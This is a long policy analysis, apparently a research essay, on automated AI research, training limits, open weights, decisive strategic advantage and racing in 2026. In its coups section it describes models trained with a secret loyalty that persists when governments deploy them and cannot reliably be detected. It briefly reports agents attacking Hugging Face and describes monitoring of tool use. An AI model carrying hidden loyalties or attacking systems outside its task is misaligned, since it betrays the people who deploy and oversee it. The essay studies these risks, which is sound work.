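| The same | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| A tenth | 9 months | 17 months | 2.5 years |
| A hundredth | 2.5 years | 8 years | 25 years |
| A ten-thousandth | 25 years | 250 years | 2,500 years |

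The dispute about bottlenecks hardly affects this gap, because if experiments are the scarce input, the smaller project can also run only a hundredth as many of them. The dispute is about whether either project's loop would speed up at all.

In practice, the smaller project could also copy what others publish. If public methods improved threefold a year, they would improve almost 16-fold in the 30 months that the smaller project needs for its own doubling, so it would do better to wait and download the next model. A strict limit on training and research would cut off most of these improvements. The smaller project would then depend on its own loop, which would still be slow.

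### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR staff work inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch AI's index have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

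Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, while a lot of research is deciding which question to ask. Outsiders also can't check most of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority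 of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers.

The result surprised some well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Mowshowitz points out that, apart from a jump at Mythos, the acceleration is clearly visible only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Anyone who judges AI's effect on AI research from published models will therefore notice a change late.

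If models make researchers twice as productive but new ideas keep getting harder to find, the pace of progress can double and then slow down again, so one doubling does not show that the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues had published their estimate of 9%, against a required 15%, seven weeks earlier. An acceleration as large as METR's suggests that the true figure may now be higher than 9%, but METR did not measure it.

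### How well public models could do the research

Anthropic's acceleration depended on its models, chips and staff. Organisations outside the frontier companies can download a substitute only for the models, so it matters how good that substitute is.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best public model, does quite well on public benchmarks. Anthropic may not have had a model as strong in-house until about May 2026, and the acceleration was probably under way by then. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. If Kimi K3.1 Pro were as good at research as its scores suggest, it would be only about two months of Anthropic's progress behind those models, but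 private tests suggest a wider gap.

Software and research tasks give a more direct comparison. METR measures how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Mozilla used these data to estimate that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind the best closed ones. Tadepalli, using the same kind of data, reports that the length of task frontier models can complete has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. A lag of 4.4 months is therefore about one doubling, so open-weight models can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. If frontier progress has sped up lately, the gap in task length is larger.

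If a public model can only do tasks half as long as the best closed model can, it leaves people with much more of the work. From the mix of short and long tasks in METR's test, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the length of tasks AI can do lets it take over about 60% of the work that people still have to do. If the best closed model left people 10% of the work in AI research, a public model one doubling behind would leave them about 25%. Tadepalli's range for the mix of tasks is wide, so the public model's figure could be anywhere from 14% to 37%.

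Extra chips can't easily make up for this, because more copies of a model don't help with tasks that none of them can do. Under the standard assumptions of Tadepalli's model, a team using the public AI model could do at most about a tenth as much research as the same team using the closed one, even with unlimited chips in both cases. The real difference would be smaller because chips are limited. The estimate also relies on the crude assumption that an AI model can do every task below a certain length and none above it. A better test would compare what the same team achieved on the same research project with each model.

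### A state or a large firm with many chips

danielms is probably wrong that nobody outside the frontier companies has enough chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest belongs to other large technology companies, and governments can buy or requisition chips too.

The Chinese developers that publish the strongest open-weight models already have the weights and experienced researchers. By Parrack's figures, a leading Chinese company would progress about half as fast as an American company with equally good models. Chinese models are also somewhat weaker, so people have to do more of the work. A government that pooled several companies' chips could narrow the gap in computing power, but not in model capabilities.

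A large firm without its own AI researchers would find it harder to start automated AI research. As long as the best public model leaves a quarter of the work to people, the firm has to hire scarce specialists whom every frontier company also wants. This obstacle shrinks as public models improve, and would largely disappear if a downloadable model could do all the tasks.

So a state or a large firm could probably use public weights to speed up its research to some extent, as Anthropic did with models that were closed at the time. Whether its research would keep accelerating depends on r and the need for experiments, the same unknowns as for the frontier companies. A training limit that applied only to today's frontier companies would not prevent this.

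### A small group

Suppose a small group has only the 16 Nvidia H100 chips that MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep outside monitored sites. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 3,000 gigabytes, so it doesn't fit on the chips, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. GLM-5.3 fits but takes up more than half the memory, so the group would have to choose between running AI researchers and running their experiments.

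A project with 100,000 similar chips would have 6,250 times as many as the group. If λ is 0.5, the group would progress about 79 times more slowly, so a doubling that takes the larger project three months would take the group about 20 years. In a social media post that Mowshowitz quotes, Peter Wildeford guessed that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than outsiders. His figure is rough, but it also suggests a large gap in compute.

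A small group can still fine-tune a public model or improve its scaffolding, but each improvement barely speeds up the next, so the improvements don't form a feedback loop.

It is harder to rule out that many small groups could start automated AI research together. In the formula, a hundred projects that each have a hundredth of the chips match the research effort of one large project, if they share their results at once and avoid repeating each other's work. Open-source developers already share improvements to scaffolding and fine-tuning in roughly this way. But they are unlikely to coordinate as well as one company, and nobody would direct thousands of volunteers' chips towards the same goal. As algorithms improve, small groups will also be able to do research that needs a large cluster today, though groups with large clusters will by then be doing more ambitious research.

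### What a limit on training runs does to the loop

A limit on the largest training runs would not restrict most AI research, since experiments used most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and, according to Cunningham and colleagues, use a similar share at Chinese companies. A company could also move the chips it no longer needed for final training runs to experiments or to running more AI researchers.

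Some useful experiments are too small to reach even MIRI's thresholds. A run with a thousandth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute would use just under 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins, and 16 H100 chips could finish it in about a week. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is right, an experiment a thousandth that size would need the inspectors' approval but would still be far below the size at which the ban applies.

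The findings from these experiments weaken the limit. If AI doubled the pace of improvement that MIRI assumes, a developer could match DeepSeek-V4-Pro without breaking the ban after about one year instead of two. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of a tenfold gain each year, which counts improvements at every stage of development, including post-training. Eth and Davidson expect that rapid software progress would quickly make measures based on computing power outdated for the leading developers.

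A limit would still slow the loop, because much recent progress came from larger training runs. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in the length of tasks models can do, and more compute for the rest. If training compute stopped growing and nothing else changed, task length would double about every 285 days instead of every 131. If AI also made algorithms improve twice as fast, the doubling time would fall to about 142 days, so the limit would slightly more than cancel the acceleration. This simple calculation uses uncertain figures and ignores any dependence of algorithmic progress on larger runs.

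There is some evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which better pre-training algorithms made small models about 1.5 times as efficient each year and frontier-sized models about 2.5 times. Over three years, the gains would be roughly 3-fold and 16-fold. If researchers have to work at a large scale to find the larger gains, a cap as low as MIRI's would prevent much of the progress that the loop depends on.

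The loop could also run out of improvements that are easy to find with small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where researchers can check results easily, such as in making inference more efficient, and less in designing new kinds of model. Some of the easy-to-check improvements have low limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Progress would then speed up briefly and stall until AI could help with the harder parts too.

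Experiments close to the size of the largest models are scarce today because those models keep growing. A training limit would stop that growth, and companies that kept buying chips could run more of these experiments every year. If Whitfill and Wu are right that researchers need such experiments, the companies would get better at building models of the permitted size and would be ready to build much stronger ones if the limit ended.

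Stopping automated AI research would take rules on the research itself. Eth and Davidson want continuous monitoring of companies' research progress and tests of their most powerful internal models. Amodei's speed limit would not cover a model that anyone can download. MIRI's draft would restrict research into better training methods and put all larger groups of chips under monitoring, so it would also cover a state or firm that used public weights to do AI research. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but to know whether the agents there are answering customers or designing the next model, they would have to examine the agents' work.

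## Whether a lead of a few months can be decisive

Some people fear that the first project to automate AI research could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), and *counter considerations on ai arms races* quotes his definition, a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination".

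Bostrom thought that whether a lead of a few months could be decisive depended on how long AI took to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If it took days, the leading project would probably finish before any other had started, while over decades several projects would keep pace with one another. For anything in between, he compared that time with the gap between leaders and runners-up in past technological races, which was usually a few months to a few years.

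### From Bostrom to the present arguments

Critics soon questioned whether one project could outgrow everyone else. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of the chapter led by Katja Grace, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's armed forces if it became 1,000 times as productive. At 10,000 times, it would have a modest share of world output. Another participant replied that the team would not need to outproduce the world if it could steal, or overpower a few armies. Christiano agreed that a very fast change could be decisive, especially if it surprised people, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Frontier companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year, so they would need to become only a few hundred times as productive to match the output of Christiano's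 team at 10,000 times.

The group also discussed the atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 to 1949. One participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and industry to Germany. The four-year American lead did not bring domination, partly because the country had few bombs at first and partly because it chose not to use them that way.

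Later writers think AI could bring domination much faster. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his claim that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI progress became explosive, because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from far stronger ones. It also quotes *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But the conquistadors also had many local allies and brought diseases to which the Aztecs had no immunity.

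The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a lead in AI would not necessarily let the leader dominate its rivals. They say very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival that had only today's models, but perhaps not one whose AI was slightly weaker. A decisive advantage may therefore require a large lead, which is hard to get when others follow closely.

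### How much ability four months buys

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If ability (the software level in the growth model of automated research) doubles every T months, a project that is L months ahead has 2^(L/T) times its rival's ability.

| Ability doubles every | 1-month lead | 4-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.26 times | 2 times |
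| 131 days | 1.2 times | 1.9 times | 7 times |
| 66 days | 1.4 times | 3.6 times | 46 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

The 131-day row uses the rate at which the length of tasks frontier models can complete has doubled since 2023, and the 66-day row uses twice that rate. Both rows are only a guide, since a model that can do tasks twice as long does not necessarily do twice as much useful work.

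The number of chips matters too. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. Suppose a Chinese project were four months ahead. If ability doubled once a year, China could do only about a seventh as much AI work as the United States. If it doubled every month, China could do nearly twice as much. So a lead of a few months probably matters little at the pace of recent years, but could matter a great deal if automated research kept accelerating.

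Faster progress widens the capability gap between a leader and its rival, but it doesn't make the lead last longer. A rival four months behind still reaches the leader's present level in four months unless the leader slows it down, so the leader has to act quickly to do anything before then.

### Turning a lead into power

Anthropic expects that a government could within weeks deploy a new AI capability for finding software flaws or directing drone swarms. Building the drones takes longer, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Earning money from AI also takes time, because customers have to adopt a product before it earns much. Anthropic wants a long American lead but thinks "race" is misleading, because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good.

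The leader also has to keep its methods secret. A company that hides its best model can't sell it, so it can keep it hidden only as long as investors are patient. A government could pay for a secret project out of taxes, but rivals' spies would have a strong reason to look for it.

Nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, works out how much a country must stand to gain before a nuclear first strike is worth the risk:

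gain needed = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the other side's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of the attack, which is small enough by comparison to ignore. If the strike has a 50% chance of success, the gain must be at least as large as the damage from retaliation for the strike to be worthwhile. At 10% it must be nine times as large, and at 99% only about a hundredth as large. An AI lead would therefore have to make success close to certain to undermine deterrence.

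The same paper assumes that nobody can retaliate in the race for AGI (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work), because the winner immediately dominates everything. Critics dispute this. A country that had just lost the race would still have its missile submarines, and the winner would have to find them all to prevent retaliation.

If AI speeds up science, a country with a lead in AI might find weaknesses in a rival's weapons faster than the rival can replace them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) uses the American Columbia-class submarine as an example. Construction of the first one began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. But to exploit a weakness, the leading country may also have to build sensors and weapons in large numbers, and a four-month lead leaves little time for that.

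Rivals could also attack the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any project that seems close to a monopoly on superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction and think the threat could deter everyone from seeking such a monopoly. The threat works only if rivals notice a project in time to stop it. A single enormous training run is easier to notice than gradual software improvements, and when ability doubles every month, governments have little time to agree on a response.

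A lead can start a war even if it isn't decisive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent what they see as an existential threat to their sovereignty. They would act on what they believed about a lead, even if they were wrong. A country could also misjudge its own position. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that the other side had already broken into its systems.

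### What unreleased models found about encryption

The events of November and December 2026 are the closest thing to a test of how valuable such secret knowledge is. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found new results about lattice cryptography. This kind of encryption relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and governments are adopting it because they expect future quantum computers to break older methods. Anthropic shared the results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later in four papers. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of lattice-based systems.

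The attack needs a quantum computer and works on structured lattices, whose regular patterns make encryption more efficient. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, roughly n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the size of each structured part. Cryptographers cared because making n larger adds much less protection against the new attack than people had believed. When n doubles from 256 to 512, an exponential running time of 2^n grows from 2^256 to 2^512, while n^(log₂ n) grows only from 2^64 to 2^81.

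But the real attack needs an enormous amount of extra computation that this comparison leaves out. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of cryptographers, reported in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even the weakest versions of the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations and are still far beyond what anyone can run. Both standards also keep n at 256 and get stronger by adding more structured parts, so the improvement does not apply to them directly. The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether that will ever make it practical. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, and NIST (2026), the agency that issues them, remains confident in their security.

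Anthropic thus had a result of great interest to every government before anyone else did, but could not have used it to read any messages. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already reported a similar result, in which Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, without endangering any system in use.

Two days after the lattice papers, American agencies announced the more serious news that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had learned of a discovery through classified channels, confirmed that it was new, valid and separate from the lattice work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate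 from Anthropic research*). The centre's chief technology officer did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery and called it "the domain of national security".

Neither government has said which algorithms are affected. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), relays press reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic made discoveries that led to the warning. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects clues from outsiders. One of them, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, makes an educated guess from the NSA's advice that an ordinary computer may be able to attack some widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, which help secure web traffic.

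If the reports are right, more than one company made such discoveries at about the same time, so neither was alone in making them. But a government that learned of a weakness and told nobody could benefit for much longer than its lead in AI lasted. Britain wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems to new encryption by the end of 2030, and American agencies have until 2035 to finish. The NSA also says that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. Finding a weakness a few months early could therefore give a government years of intelligence. That would be a serious advantage, though far short of world domination. The two governments knew enough to start fixing the problem because the companies told them.

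### Seizing power at home

A small group that wanted to take over its own country would not have to find a rival's nuclear-armed submarines. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a few people seize power without the broad support that coups have needed so far. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could train models with a secret loyalty that would persist when the models were used throughout the government and armed forces. Or company executives could reserve the strongest models for themselves and use them to plan, hack and build weapons before others had anything comparable.

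In August 1991, a group of Soviet leaders sent tanks into Moscow to take power. The plot collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. AI soldiers loyal to the plotters might have stormed it.

A lead of a few months matters more in a coup than between nuclear powers, because a coup can succeed in days and its victims have no equivalent of a nuclear deterrent. The relevant lead is the one people inside an AI company have over everyone else in the country, and it already exists because companies use their best models for months before selling them. Current models are still poor substitutes for soldiers and officials, though, so a group that relied on them alone would probably fail.

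### What a public floor changes

Strong public models narrow some of these leads by giving everyone a minimum level of AI. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that a slightly weaker AI is enough to avoid defeat, a country that can download a model four months behind the frontier is much safer than one with no good model. Journalists, courts and opposition parties could also use such a model to check what officials and companies do, without going through a company that a would-be dictator controlled.

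Public models protect least against a decisive lead when AI is improving fastest, which is also when such a lead is most dangerous. If ability doubles yearly, public models that lag by four months have about four-fifths of the frontier's ability, but if it doubles monthly, they have a sixteenth. Weights are also useless without chips, and a small country can't run millions of agents however good the model is. A public model trained with a secret loyalty could even spread the problem, since people who inspect weights can't yet reliably detect such loyalties.

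Once a downloadable model can repeat a cryptographic discovery that only two companies and a few governments know about, those governments lose their exclusive advantage. But anyone still using the old encryption then faces many more potential attackers.

### Runaway leads and hidden ones

A limit that bound every frontier developer would keep the lead from growing, because nobody could train the next model. The lead would shrink if the limit were set at today's frontier, and would stay about the same if the limit were as low as MIRI's.

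The danger is that someone cheats. Suppose everyone else stops and a secret project has a tenth as many chips as a frontier company. With the λ of 0.5 that Parrack's figures imply, it would progress about a third as fast as the company did before the halt. If it started with the company's best unreleased model, it would be almost four months ahead after a year and nearly a year ahead after three. If it had to start from public weights four months behind, it would need about a year to catch up with the closed models. Inspectors would therefore have most reason to watch the frontier companies and anyone who might have stolen their weights.

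The project would also have to stay hidden. In about eleven weeks at full speed, 10,000 H100 chips could do as much computing as GPT-5's training is thought to have taken. With their cooling, they would draw roughly 14 megawatts, about as much as 11,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to look for such sites through chip sales, power use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Their treaty also allows its members to disrupt a project that continues anyway. A rival's large training run looks like ordinary business without the treaty, but under it an undeclared run of that size would be evidence of cheating, which would make the threat of sabotage more credible.

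Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement they propose would create some new openings for authoritarian power, though they think it would create fewer than the present course does. It would give the American and Chinese governments great authority over computing, which officials could abuse. It would also let companies keep the unreleased models they have already made. A company could still set thousands of copies to look for weaknesses in encryption, and a limit on training would not give anyone outside the company the right to know what the copies found.

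## What a training limit does to racing

Safety work takes time, so companies and governments that want to be first with stronger AI have a reason to skimp on it. This makes racing risky even if the winner would gain much less than a decisive strategic advantage. A training limit could remove part of the reason to hurry, but only in the races it stops.

### A model with two teams

The best-known account of this risk is a game theory paper, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster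 with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. They choose the same safety level, so each wins half the time. One team then considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

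- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains ε × s × e / μ.
- Half the time it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. It loses ε/2.

The team keeps cutting as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The gain shrinks as safety falls, and the two are equal when

s = μ / (2e)

At that point neither team benefits from changing its choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. With n teams, the 2 becomes n. Each team in a large field is unlikely to win anyway, so it risks less by being careless. (If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution.)

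The result depends on what teams know about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own, weak teams take risks that strong teams avoid. If all capabilities are known to everyone, the leader's safety level depends on Δ, its lead over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would need a safety level lower than the leader's by Δ. Taking that risk is no longer worthwhile for the runner-up once the leader's safety level is down to Δ/e, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions.

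The table shows the chance of disaster for completely hostile teams (e = 1) when μ is 1.5. The values are arbitrary, so only the pattern matters.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 85% | 86% | 86% |

More teams and more knowledge usually make the race more dangerous, but Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. If teams are not very hostile and cutting corners on safety helps a lot, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Extra teams can also lower the danger if capability matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins a crowded race.

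### What public weights change in the model

Public weights let more developers start near the frontier, which raises the number of teams (n), and make those developers more alike in capability, which lowers μ. Both changes make the teams less careful. Public weights also give the leader a visible rival only a few months behind, since anyone can test a public model.

Public weights add a handful of teams to the race rather than thousands, because a team that downloads a strong model still needs the chips and staff to train the next one.

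Public models may also lower enmity (e in the model), because a company that expects to download something nearly as good within six months has less to fear from a rival's success. When nobody knows anyone's capability, safety depends on e multiplied by the number of teams (n), so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are exactly as careful as two with an enmity of 1. The model doesn't determine which effect is stronger in practice.

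A limit that binds every team works like a minimum safety level, since a team can't get ahead by going below it. Restraint by one team can help too, although the paper doesn't discuss this case. Suppose one of the two hostile teams in the table commits to complete safety, and neither knows its capability. The other no longer has to give up as much safety to win, and its best reply is to raise its safety from 0.75 to about 0.9. The chance of disaster falls from 25% to about 6%. The committed team wins about 44% of the time instead of 50%, but it is still better off because its wins never end in disaster.

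This works only if the other team believes the commitment. Outside evaluators of the kind Amodei wants could make it believable. But their reports could also reveal how close the race is, and in this model that knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous.

The model covers only one race and one disaster, which ruins everyone. Real companies race again every few months, and they can learn from serious accidents that don't ruin everyone.

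### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Some of the companies' own rules work as the model predicts. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets requirements the company must meet before it builds or releases a model with dangerous abilities. Since April 2025, the framework has allowed OpenAI to relax them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short, because it thought stopping would help little if competitors continued.

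The need to earn back a model's cost adds to the pressure. Dean Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI plan and now runs OpenAI's strategic futures team. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that companies have only a few months after a release to recover that cost before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Ball was criticising government limits on access to new models, and wrote that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window". A company that delays a release for extra safety tests also loses some of that time.

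### Models that companies slowed down in 2026

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 after announcing on the 7th, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that this may have been the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release in the spring, but that model was already finished.

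According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned run on hold. It also began to monitor all training and testing in which models at least as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if a serious alert can't be ruled out as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covers. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the "critical" rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the company would restrict who could use Astra's most dangerous skills.

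A rule written in advance therefore slowed a leading company in the middle of a race. But OpenAI acted only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a two-week pause uses up little of a three-to-seven-month lead over public models. OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite the framework.

Other motives are possible. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions that cynics suspected the companies of trying to keep competitors out, cut spending before selling shares, or hide a shortage of chips. He also notes that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were content for others to lead at the frontier. Both companies own large stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, so they can profit from the race without leading it.

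### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the countries' first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

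Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the alert channel at their summit in Washington a few days later. They also agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House now calls "super intelligence". They planned a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

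In November Bessent added the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a person's involvement.

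None of this slows anyone's training. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That week, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

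The dialogue could still make racing somewhat safer. The two countries could use the channel to keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would quickly raise hostility. Sharing test methods can also make safety work easier for both, and it is less risky than sharing results because neither country learns how far along the other is.

### Whether public weights already slow the race

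Some people think public weights already have part of the effect of a training limit because they make it less profitable to be first. In *An open letter to Dario*, published the day Amodei first called for pacing, software engineer Jake Gold (2026) asks for a law requiring companies to release open weights for any AI model they offer to the public. He expects the big companies to write any other regulation in their own favour, and thinks they could not evade this one.

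Ball also believes that public weights slow the frontier, but he regrets it. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) describes posts from July 2026 in which he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". He argued that if a free model soon matches each expensive one, investors have less reason to pay for the next training run, and in the end perhaps only governments will. Neil Chilson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that spreading AI to more users is also a kind of acceleration. Ball agreed that public models help AI spread, but held to his claim about investment.

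Ball works for a company that competes with these models, though he may still be right. Prices have come under pressure. Over eight days in July, Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot all released models priced well below the leading models, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*. But only Moonshot's was about to become open-weight, so much of this pressure would exist without public weights.

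The leaders' income has not collapsed so far either. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that Anthropic expected its first operating profit and $10.9 billion in revenue for the second quarter of 2026, more than twice the first quarter's revenue. The essay argues that users still get most of the value because competing models are so similar.

Public weights may even speed up the race. In *The summer of open weights*, the blogger Alderson writes that frontier companies can escape falling prices by staying clearly ahead in ability or by making their models much more efficient. Both take more research. The venture investor Tunguz also expects competition to speed up innovation.

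Which side is right may depend on the length of the lag. A company that can sell a model for several months before a free one matches it can still earn back its costs, but only if it moves on quickly to the next model. With no lag, the investment makes little sense. Today's lag of three to seven months seems long enough to sustain investment and short enough to keep companies hurrying. Gold's law would cut the lag to zero for every model on sale, which would probably slow commercial investment.

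The law would also give everyone access to each new model's hacking capabilities on the day of release. It exempts models that companies keep for internal use, so a company could hide its strongest model, use it for its own research and sell only the results. Governments that fear a rival's AI would keep funding development regardless of profits.

Open-weight models could also come to slow racing less, even without intervention, because their developers need funding. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would be the first to have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of 2026.

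### Races that a limit ends and races that continue

A limit at today's frontier would end the race to train larger models if it bound everyone. Developers behind the frontier would still race to catch up. As free models caught up, the leaders would have nothing better to sell, so they would have a strong commercial reason to get the limit lifted. A cap as low as MIRI's would also stop most of the catching up. That would protect the leaders' income, but the companies kept behind would have more reason to oppose the cap.

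Companies would still race under Amodei's speed limit, but they would gain less by rushing. If a company has to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, it gains nothing by skipping a month of safety tests that it could run during the wait.

A cap on computing alone would probably intensify the race for better algorithms, because better methods would be the only way to get a stronger model. These methods would also be easy to keep secret. MIRI's draft would limit this race too.

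Companies would also keep competing on products, so they would be tempted to skimp on safety when using finished models instead of when training new ones. For example, they would be tempted to cut monitoring that uses a fifth as much computing as the work it covers.

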